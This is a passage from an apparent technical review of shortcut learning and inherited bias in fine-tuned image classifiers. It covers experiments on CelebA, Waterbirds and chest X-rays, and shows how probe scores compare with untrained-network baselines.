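- They pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which people often appeared with dogs but never with cats. The new data were 485 cats and 485 dogs, all without people.
- They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women from CelebA. The new data were 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of old and young people within each gender.
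- They took an ordinary ImageNet network, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and overlaid the test images with chain-link patterns or yellow circles, which ImageNet networks associate with fences and tennis balls.

| New training data | New head on frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Various datasets without yellow squares | Sensitive to the square | Sensitive, but less so |
| CIFAR-10 with squares added at random | Still partly sensitive | No longer sensitive |
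| Cats and dogs without people | Sensitive to people | Sensitive to people |
| Faces with age and gender unrelated | Sensitive to gender | Sensitive to gender |
| CIFAR-10 without fences or tennis balls | Overlays skew the predictions | Overlays skew the predictions |

The paper plots the success rates without printing their values, so the direction of each effect is easier to read than its size. Adding the square to more dogs made the pretrained network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on sensitivity after transfer. The strength of a bias in the pretrained network is therefore a poor predictor of its strength after transfer.

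ResNet-18 may also be an unfavourable case, since the other architectures were more resistant to the square on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, so a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning might have given different results.

### Missing cues and uninformative cues

New training data can be "free of the bias" either because the cue is missing or because it is present but unrelated to the label. A missing cue can still influence the fine-tuned model. Salman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a linear classifier never changes its response to a cue perpendicular to all the new images. Such features stayed fixed in the two-layer linear model for the same reason, but here the preserved feature is a shortcut.

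Now suppose the new images do contain the cue, but at random. Let $t$ be $+1$ when the cue is present and $-1$ when it is absent, equally often and independently of everything else. A linear classifier gives the cue the weight $c$ and the rest of the image, $x$, the weights $w$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x + ct - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top x - y)^2\big] + c^2 ,$$

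which is lowest at $c = 0$. With enough images, training removes the cue's influence. This agrees with the result for full fine-tuning on images with random squares.

A new head on a frozen backbone can ignore a yellow square only if it can separate the classes along directions in the feature vector that the square doesn't disturb. If pretraining has made the network represent the square much as it represents a dog, the directions that separate the classes probably overlap with those the square disturbs. Full fine-tuning has more freedom because it can also change the layers that detect the square.

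It is harder to explain why the effect of gender persisted for faces, since gender had no relation to age in the new data and every layer could change. It may have persisted because the new task was the same as the old one. The backbone already had useful features for age, with gender mixed into them, so the training errors may have been too small to separate the two.

### Correcting the bias with new data

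Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about full fine-tuning. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to classify CelebA faces by gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. Then they fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of faces without the attribute that the model classifies as having it.

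The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than the most biased control for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased for the other seven. In a regression, carryover of bias was associated with a strong correlation between the attribute and gender in the new data, and with the attribute being harder to learn than gender. Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise because they rest on 22 observations of 11 attributes.

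More data usually reduced the difference between the gender and control networks, which disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. But on a version of the COCO photograph collection in which objects strongly predicted gender, the difference grew when the number of images rose from 1,000 to 10,000. Wang and Russakovsky suspect that the models continued to learn the correlation because it was so useful.

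To see how far better data could correct the bias, they fine-tuned published backbones on different mixtures of images and left the test set unchanged. In the test set, women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags. These are the results for MoCo with 1,024 images, where AUC is the probability that the model ranks a face with eye bags above one without:

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC, new images collected | Women's false positive rate minus men's | AUC, existing images reweighted | Women's false positive rate minus men's |
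|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Collecting images to raise the share of women to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. Raising it to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting existing images was less effective. With only 128 images, larger changes to the mixture were necessary.

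The experiment shows that the mix of fine-tuning images strongly affects the final gap, which is what matters to someone deploying the model. It doesn't show how much *inherited* bias the new data removed, because at 20% the fine-tuning images themselves teach the model to associate eye bags with men, so part of the original gap came from them.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied pretraining that left out one version of a category. For example, "light hair" can mean blond or brown, and a network may have learned only one. After fine-tuning on 128 images with equal numbers of both versions, AUC on the missing version was 0.124 lower than for a network pretrained on that version. With 1,024 images, the difference shrank to 0.036. In a separate test, they raised the missing version's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30%. With 128 images, this made up for the pretraining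 gap in 6 of 12 attribute pairs.

### Why the two studies differ

Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That explains the result with random squares, but not the one with faces, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning on balanced data. Several other parts of the two CelebA experiments differ:

| | Salman and colleagues | Wang and Russakovsky |
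|---|---|---|
| Pretraining task | Age, with gender as a shortcut | Gender itself |
| New task | Age again | A different attribute |
| New training images | 10,000 | Mostly 1,024, but from 16 to about 130,000 |
| Relation of cue to label in new data | None | Varied from none to very strong |
| Learning rate | Fixed | Chosen by a search |
| Question | Is any extra sensitivity to gender left? | How large is the error gap, and can better data reduce it? |

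The last row resolves part of the disagreement by showing that new data can greatly reduce a model's error gap while leaving it slightly more sensitive to gender than a model with unbiased pretraining. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the rest, since the inherited difference for eye bags vanished at about 4,096 images while the one for age persisted at 10,000. Repeating the same task seems the most likely cause, but neither study changed that factor alone.

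### BEE: naming shortcuts from class weights

These experiments tested cues that the researchers already suspected. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) presents BEE, a method for finding unknown ones. BEE uses a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same vector space. It examines a linear probe, since only a linear layer changes and the backbone stays frozen, although some of the paper's captions call the resulting classifier "fine-tuned".

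1. Start from the zero-shot head, in which the weights $w_k^0$ of each class $k$ are the text vector of its name.
2. Train the head on labelled images from the new dataset, which moves the weights to $w_k^*$. If many photographs of fire trucks include firefighters, the weights for "fire truck" will tend to move towards the vector for firefighters.
3. Generate captions for the training images and extract short phrases from them. Remove words that name or define a class, with a language model or WordNet, a database of word relations. This left 294 phrases for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet.
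4. Embed each phrase $c$ as $M(c)$ and score it for each class:

$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{*\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{*\top} M(c).$$

5. Sort the scores for each class and smooth the curve. Keep the phrases above the point where the curve falls furthest below a straight line from its first value to its last.

On its website, the research group bit-ml describes the drift $w_k^* - w_k^0$ as the sign of a shortcut, but the score uses only the final weights. In an invented example, "firemen" has a similarity of 0.28 with "fire truck" before training and 0.30 afterward. "Firemen" would score highly even though training added only 0.02. Subtracting the starting similarity would help show which shortcuts were learned from the new dataset and which associations were already in CLIP.

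On Waterbirds, BEE found "forest floor" and "bamboo forest" for landbirds, and "swimming in the water", "boat" and "lifeguard" for waterbirds. On CelebA it found "man", "hat" and "actor" for non-blond hair, but nothing for blond hair. To check candidates from ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 with the suspected cue, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts:

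| Animal | Added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrong class suggested by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

Accuracy could also fall because the animal is smaller or partly hidden in a crowded picture, but that wouldn't explain why the model so often chose the predicted wrong class. In a smaller test with another image generator, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 50% when the images included firefighters, and every error was "fire truck". These are three selected examples, so they show that BEE can find real shortcuts but not how often its candidates are correct.

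A test on Waterbirds gives some evidence about the whole list of phrases. Păduraru and colleagues removed all training images in which bird and background disagreed, then trained the head with a penalty that pushes all classes to be equally similar to each listed phrase. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. With randomly chosen phrases, it reached 46.6%. On CelebA, the same method raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

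The shortcuts may come more from the new dataset than from CLIP, because networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP make similar errors. One ResNet-50 recognised only 30.1% of the peafowl shown with firemen, but another ResNet-50 with different published weights recognised 80.1%, so ImageNet images alone don't determine how strong the shortcut becomes. On Waterbirds, CLIP's zero-shot classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% before any further training, lower than the 43.2% of the head trained on perfectly skewed data. At least some of that weakness was therefore already present, whether in CLIP's features or in how well they match the class names.

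### What a probe can predict before fine-tuning

None of these three studies probes a pretrained backbone for many cues and then counts how many become shortcuts after full fine-tuning, but their results suggest how well probing would predict which cues become shortcuts.

A probe that only measures whether the cue is readable isn't enough to predict which biases carry over. Wang and Russakovsky used the same gender backbone for all 11 attributes, so a probe for gender would have given the same score each time, yet only four attributes inherited the bias. A forecast must also account for the new task, the number of images and the correlation between cue and label.

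A better test is to fit a head for the new task on the frozen pretrained backbone, then add or remove the cue in held-out images. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, every cue that affected the fully fine-tuned model also affected a new head on the frozen backbone. However, full fine-tuning on images with random squares removed the square's effect, while the model with the frozen backbone remained sensitive to it. The test would therefore have given useful warnings but also a false alarm. This evidence comes from only a few cues, chosen because they seemed likely to carry over.

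The size of the effect is harder to predict. The networks that Păduraru and colleagues tested include vision transformers from the SWAG family in two versions, "linear", with a new head on a frozen backbone, and "end-to-end", with full fine-tuning. These are their accuracies on the pictures with added cues:

| Backbone | Peafowl with firemen: linear | Peafowl with firemen: end-to-end | Bernese mountain dog with shrimp: linear | Bernese mountain dog with shrimp: end-to-end |
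|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 72.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Without the cues, all the models scored above 95%. Full fine-tuning made the shrimp shortcut much stronger in one backbone and much weaker in another. The linear and fully fine-tuned versions also process images at different sizes, so fine-tuning may not be the only cause. Even so, the linear version's accuracy would have been a poor estimate of the fully fine-tuned version's.

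A probe on the pretrained backbone can also miss shortcuts that develop during fine-tuning. On CelebA, fine-tuning made hair colour much easier to read than it was in the ImageNet backbone, and it could do the same for a spurious feature. BEE can miss shortcuts too, because it names only cues that appear in captions and that CLIP's vectors preserve. Păduraru and colleagues warn that those vectors may lose low-level details, so BEE might miss a small yellow square in the corner of an image, for example.

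## Chest X-rays: probes for patient attributes, drains and scanner traces

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew what the shortcut was and could remove it or rebalance the images. Chest X-rays are harder. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients already under treatment. A classifier can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (On this ranking measure, 0.5 is chance.)

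The labels for such shortcuts are incomplete. In NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, non-experts labelled drains in only 3,709 images, all of patients with pneumothorax. For the other patients, researchers rely on a network trained on those labels. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye, and three contained a drain that the network had missed.

Other suspected shortcuts are medically related to disease; older patients, for example, have more heart and lung disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, point out that sex is a direct cause of some diseases, while race may be linked to disease indirectly, through socioeconomic status. A model should ignore the background completely on Waterbirds, but the right amount of reliance on a patient's age or sex may be above zero, and nobody knows exactly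 what it is.

### Reading race from a disease classifier

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, so body size doesn't explain the result. They also froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer on it, which could predict race. They concluded that disease classifiers are at risk of using race in their decisions.

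Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined whether this test supports that conclusion. They trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect 14 conditions in CheXpert, a dataset of 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients. They then fitted the new layer for race to this backbone and to three others. These are the AUCs for telling each group from the other two:

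| Frozen backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the second row, race was just as readable from a backbone trained only on White patients as from the one trained on everybody, even though racial differences can't help a network predict disease when every patient in the training set is White. Race was also just as readable from the ImageNet backbone, which had never trained on a medical image. For sex, all three trained backbones gave AUCs above 0.90, including one trained only on men. These scores are therefore no evidence that the disease classifier learned to recognise race or sex in order to detect disease.

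Glocker and colleagues use three cases to explain the problem. A disease and an attribute may depend on different features, so a backbone trained only on the disease may not encode the attribute. They may depend on the same features but combine them differently. Or they may depend on the same combination, so that predicting one also predicts the other. The first case can be detected because a probe will fail, but a probe can't distinguish the other two.

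In the second case, for example, the disease score might be $g_1 + g_2$ and the best probe for sex $g_1 - g_2$. These directions are perpendicular, so moving the features along the probe's direction leaves the disease score unchanged, as in the mallard example. In the third case, the disease score and the probe would both be $g_1 + g_2$, but the probe could be just as accurate.

Glocker and colleagues therefore call a successful probe a necessary but not sufficient condition for the model using the probed information. They compare probing to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown false-positive rate.

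### Rebalanced tests, joint training and inspection of the features

To look for better evidence, Glocker and colleagues began with the errors themselves. A single decision threshold can produce different error rates in two groups simply because the groups differ in age or in how common the disease is. They therefore resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. They repeated this on MIMIC-CXR, a second dataset with 183,207 scans. "Wrongly cleared" is the share of patients with some finding whom the model labelled "no finding", and pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs:

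| Measure and dataset | White, original test | Black, original test | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly cleared, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

After resampling, the gap in wrongly cleared patients nearly vanished, so most of it came from the make-up of the test set. Swapping the training sets supports this, since the rate for Black patients on the original CheXpert test set was 23% whether the model had trained on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. The gap for effusion remained after resampling. On MIMIC-CXR, the lower detection rate for Black patients came with fewer false alarms, which suggests a shifted threshold. On CheXpert, the model was also slightly worse at separating Black patients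 with effusion from those without (AUC 0.85, compared with 0.87 for White patients).

They also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race carried useful information about disease, the extra labels might have improved disease detection, but accuracy hardly changed. This alone is weak evidence that race isn't useful, because the disease-only model might already have used race without those labels. But race was encoded much less clearly in that model's backbone, where a probe for race had an average AUC about 0.17 below that of the jointly trained network.

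Finally, Glocker and colleagues plotted the features along the directions in which they vary most. In the disease model, the direction of greatest variation separated patients with and without disease, and neither race nor sex formed a visible pattern. Younger patients did cluster towards "no finding", as expected. In the jointly trained network, sex, disease and race varied mostly along different directions. However, statistical tests showed small differences between racial groups in the disease scores, including lower scores for effusion among Black patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they warn that their plots could miss weak effects. A direct test of whether a model uses racial information would have to change that information inside the model, and none of these tests does so.

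### Readability and error gaps across many models

A single probe score can't show whether a disease classifier uses an attribute, but comparing many classifiers may give a better indication. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. They started DenseNet-121 networks from ImageNet weights and varied the disease, the patient attribute, the training method and the settings. They then froze each backbone and fitted a logistic regression to predict the attribute.

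For each model they also measured an error gap between two groups, such as patients over 80 and patients under 40. For "no finding" it was the difference in the share of ill patients whom the model called healthy, and for specific diseases it was the difference in the share of missed cases. The gaps were as large as 30 percentage points for age. Among models with an AUC of at least 0.7, those from which the attribute was more readable tended to have larger gaps:

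| Target | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) uses the same kind of correlation as a test for shortcuts. The correlation is better evidence than a single score because Yang and colleagues evaluated all the models on the same patients. A fixed difference between the groups, such as a higher rate of disease, may explain a gap, but it does not by itself explain why the gap grows as the attribute becomes easier to decode.

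The correlation still doesn't show that the models use the attribute, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. Longer training or a weaker penalty on the weights might make the attribute more readable and separately make the errors more uneven. With correlations between 0.59 and 0.82, readability accounts for about a third to two thirds of the variation in the gaps, so other causes may contribute.

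The results with altered training methods are more persuasive. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which penalises the backbone for encoding age, could close this gap while keeping overall AUC similar. Group DRO could also close it, without requiring the backbone to discard anything. Removing age from the features is therefore one way to even out the errors, but the gap could have had other causes.

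### At new hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested the models trained on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were usually more accurate elsewhere, but models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably have smaller gaps elsewhere. The correlation between the gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Of 16 combinations of target and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

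A model with similar error rates for two groups can lose that balance when new images affect one group more than the other. One model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared women and men at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about 3 points.

This is a problem for a hospital that has to choose a model before it has local data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the original hospital's data, across 42 combinations of new dataset, target and attribute. On average, choosing the model from which the attribute was hardest to predict gave smaller gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest gaps.

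The paper reports a p-value of about $10^{-93}$ for the difference between these two rules, but the test appears to compare 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same 42 results. More resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding any evidence, so the average improvement is more informative than the p-value. A low probe score may be a useful warning sign that a hospital can check in advance, even if a high one doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute.

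### Cases where readability and error gaps separate

Later studies of frozen X-ray backbones don't find the same relationship. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small networks called adapters to detect eight conditions from the features of Rad-DINO, a frozen vision transformer pretrained on chest X-rays. A probe for identifying Black patients had an AUC of 0.893 on the original features and 0.809 after a one-layer adapter, so training on disease had made race harder to predict. The AUC for sex barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.989.

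Gupta and colleagues then built adapters that combined features from four layers. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.880 with early layers and 0.951 with late layers. If more readable attributes led to larger gaps, the late layers should have had larger gaps, but some of the largest occurred with the early layers. This comparison covers only four layer combinations, whereas each of Yang and colleagues' correlations covers many models. Gupta and colleagues also measured gaps in AUC on a rebalanced test set, whereas Yang and colleagues measured error rates at a fixed threshold. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups and still make more errors in one of them at a shared threshold.

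Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the part of the frozen features that a linear model could predict from an attribute, then retrained the disease classifier on what was left. These are averages over ten findings and six backbones:

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Loss in AUC for disease after its removal |
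|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing the attribute that probes decoded most accurately reduced the classifier's performance least. Performance fell more when the removed attribute was strongly associated with the finding in the patient records. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up, so a classifier that loses information about it also loses some evidence of disease. It would therefore be misleading to call heart failure a shortcut in the same sense as a drain.

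Removing race also barely changed the accuracy gap between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Because the team retrained the classifier, the small losses show that it could work without the attribute, but they don't show that the original classifier hadn't used it. A non-linear probe could still recover sex and race after the removal. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that a similar removal of age, sex and race together reduced age gaps in the share of ill patients classified as healthy. For patients under 40, the gap fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one backbone and from 0.136 to 0.101 with another. The effect of removing an attribute therefore depends on the attribute and the measure of unfairness. Both teams used frozen backbones, so it is unclear whether their results hold after full fine-tuning.

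### Drains and scanners in MedCLIP

Drains and scanner differences leave visible traces in an image, so probes may detect them at different layers. Earlier work on convolutional networks added artificial shortcuts to medical images. Noise across the whole image affected probes at early layers, while a small red square affected them at later ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a version of CLIP pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports.

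They froze its ResNet-50 image encoder and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of the 16 building blocks and one at the final output. They trained the probes to predict disease, then split the test results by drain or scanner. PadChest is a Spanish dataset with images from two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company (IDC). These are the AUCs of the final probe:

| Target | Diseased test images | All images | By subgroup |
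|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH-CXR14 | 2,665 of 25,596 | 0.839 | 0.840 with drain, 0.812 without |
| Cardiomegaly, PadChest | 1,866 of 21,770 | 0.905 | 0.917 IDC, 0.893 Philips |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | 82 of 21,770 | 0.875 | 0.852 IDC, 0.801 Philips |

The drain gap is 0.028, much smaller than the 0.17 in the earlier network. Pedersen and colleagues also checked *calibration*. A probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% chance of disease have it. The probes were overconfident on all three targets. Calibration was slightly better for images with drains than without, hardly differed between scanners for cardiomegaly, and was worst for pneumothorax on the IDC scanner. That last group contains only four images with disease, so its calibration curve is very unreliable.

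To compare layers, Pedersen and colleagues measured *confidence*, the distance of a predicted probability from 0.5. For pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, confidence stayed low until block 13, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. For pneumothorax on PadChest, confidence jumped at block 3, which they consider consistent with scanner noise. For cardiomegaly, the confidence curves were similar across scanners and showed no clear sign of a shortcut.

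The late rise is weak evidence about drains, because it also occurred in patients with pneumothorax but no drain. Later layers may make the disease easier for the probe to detect. The difference among patients without pneumothorax is more specific to drains, but confidence doesn't show which diagnosis the probe favoured. The drain may have pushed the probe towards a false diagnosis, or the probe may have been more certain that those patients were healthy.

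The early rise is also ambiguous. Pedersen and colleagues note that IDC images carry a letter "R" in one corner, a local mark like the red square. Any link between shortcut type and depth may not be general, since Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the depth at which networks encode a shortcut varies with dataset and architecture.

The AUCs give a better reason to suspect that the probe uses scanner traces. For pneumothorax on PadChest, the overall AUC is higher than the AUC for either scanner alone. That can happen only if the probe ranks a diseased patient against a healthy one more accurately when their images come from different scanners. The group sizes imply an accuracy of about 0.94 on these mixed pairs, nearly all of which match a diseased patient on a Philips scanner with a healthy one on an IDC scanner. In the training data, pneumothorax was more than seven times as common on Philips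 images, so a probe could improve its predictions by giving those images higher scores. But the hospital may also have used the Philips scanner for sicker patients, whose lungs would look different on any machine.

Pedersen and colleagues did not fine-tune MedCLIP, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning preserves or strengthens these traces. They also fitted the probes to disease labels in skewed data, so, as on Waterbirds, the probes themselves may have learned a shortcut. Training a probe at each block to predict the drain itself, on images balanced for disease, would show more directly where information about the drain becomes readable. This would require better drain labels than NIH-CXR14 has.

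## What a high probe score proves: random features, untrained classes and other baselines

In the chest X-ray experiments, a probe could partly tell racial groups apart even when it used features from an untrained backbone. To show that a model learned a feature, a researcher therefore needs to know how high the probe would have scored without that learning.

### Why a probe can read random features

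Suppose each random feature $\psi_\omega(x)$ is a simple function of the image, with randomly drawn weights $\omega$ and values between −1 and 1. Many smooth properties $z(x)$, such as the position of an object, are weighted averages over all possible features of this kind:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)^2\big] = M .$$

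A network with $k$ random features contains a sample from that average. If the probe gives feature $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/k$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x) - z(x)\Big)^2\right] \le \frac{M}{k} .$$

Kutluozen and colleagues use this classical result to argue that a linear probe will succeed on any wide enough feature map, whether or not the network was trained. If $M$ is 9, for example, the error is at most 0.09 with 100 features and 0.004 with 2,048, the width of ResNet-50.

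The result shows only that good weights exist, and they must still be learned from a limited number of labelled images. $M$ also grows as the property becomes less smooth, and for a property like bird species it may be so large that no practical backbone is wide enough.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with two hidden numbers, each between −1 and 1. A fixed random map turned the numbers into 256 cosine waves, and a two-layer ReLU network turned those into features. With about 100 features, a probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network. It did no better on a network trained to output them.

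### How much of the feature vector a property explains

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish such networks by predicting the features from the properties. Their *reverse predictivity*, $R_{\text{rev}}^2$, is the share of the features' variance that the properties together explain. It is Lampinen and colleagues' $R_f^2$ computed for a whole list of properties at once. Suppose a feature vector has 200 entries of equal variance, of which two contain the two properties and 198 contain unrelated numbers. A probe recovers both properties exactly, but reverse predictivity is 2/200, or 0.01.

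In the simulation with 1,024 features, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. It was 0.78 for a network trained without the penalty, although a probe could read the properties just as well. The measure therefore depends on the training settings as well as on whether the network learned the properties.

A list of $r$ independent properties can't explain more variance than the $r$ directions along which the features vary most. This gives a ceiling,

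$$R_{\text{rev}}^2 \le \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest. Kutluozen and colleagues report reverse predictivity as a share of this ceiling when they compare backbones. They also measure *spectral concentration*. For this they take the $r$ strongest directions, rescale them to equal variance, and calculate the average share of each that is a linear function of the properties.

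A third test asks whether the probe still works when the images look different. The team drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and the same list of numbers controls the layout in both styles. They fitted a probe for the 12 position coordinates in one style and tested it in the other, after centring the features for each style separately. Each cell below gives the result for the pretrained backbone, then for an untrained copy:

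| Backbone | Variance explained by the probe, same style | Reverse predictivity | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86, 0.45 | 0.257, 0.023 | 0.47, 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91, 0.66 | 0.188, 0.023 | 0.46, 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.169, 0.024 | 0.48, 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91, 0.58 | 0.224, 0.028 | 0.34, 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 0.89, 0.55 | 0.186, 0.020 | 0.26, 0.02 |
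| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87, 0.45 | 0.174, 0.020 | 0.34, 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.325, 0.220 | 0.27, 0.46 |

All six vision transformers beat their untrained copies on the ordinary probe, so random features at the width of real backbones cannot fully account for the pretrained scores. But the untrained copies still explained 45% to 74% of the variance. Reverse predictivity was 7 to 11 times higher after pretraining, and spectral concentration rose from 0.02–0.04 to 0.21–0.27. Even so, the pretrained models were far from a representation made up mostly of the probed properties, and DINOv3-B/16 reached about a third of its ceiling.

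The untrained ResNet-50 scored slightly higher than the pretrained one. A researcher who fine-tuned this backbone and then measured 0.93 might conclude that a pretrained feature had survived, even though pretraining had not made it easier to read. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its untrained batch-normalisation layers had not been adjusted to the images. But their result for raw pixels supports the same warning. A probe on the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image explained 99.5% of the variance in position. When a property is this easy to read from the pixels, a high score mainly shows that the network has not discarded it.

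A fair comparison with the untrained baseline also requires choosing the probe's penalty strength separately for each backbone, using the same method each time. Kutluozen and colleagues at first used one penalty strength for every backbone, and the probe on the untrained DINOv3-B/16 explained only 33% of the variance. When they chose the penalty separately for each backbone, the probe explained 66%. Random features vary much less than pretrained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty shrinks those weights.

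The alternative measures, reverse predictivity and transfer between styles, also have problems. On 3D Shapes, a set of drawings of a single object in a plain room, an ordinary probe did equally well on DINOv3-B/16 and on its untrained copies, but reverse predictivity was 0.11 for the pretrained network and 0.67 for the untrained ones. Position, size and colour account for most of the variation in the pixels of such simple pictures, so a network that stays close to its input scores well. Coding the properties as numbers in a different way reversed the comparison in two of six cases. Transfer between styles has an exception in CLIP, whose untrained network did nearly as well as the pretrained one.

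On CelebA photographs, using the 40 attributes as properties, the pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and the untrained ones 7% to 11%. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that their variance-based measures undervalue features with low variance or a curved arrangement. In Lampinen and colleagues' work, networks relied on a hard property that explained little variance, so a small share doesn't mean a model ignores the feature. These tests used frozen backbones, so they don't show how fine-tuning changes the shares.

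### A class the network never trained on

An untrained network is a weak baseline for a feature such as "looks like an aeroplane", because a network also learns about wings, edges and sky from training on other objects. A stricter baseline is a network trained on everything except aeroplanes. This baseline is available from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training data from a finished model and compares the result with a model retrained from scratch without those data.

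Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, removed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18 with seven different methods. They then froze each backbone and fitted a new ten-class head to images from every class, including the removed one. Random guessing would score 10%. These are the results for the original, the retrained model and five of the methods:

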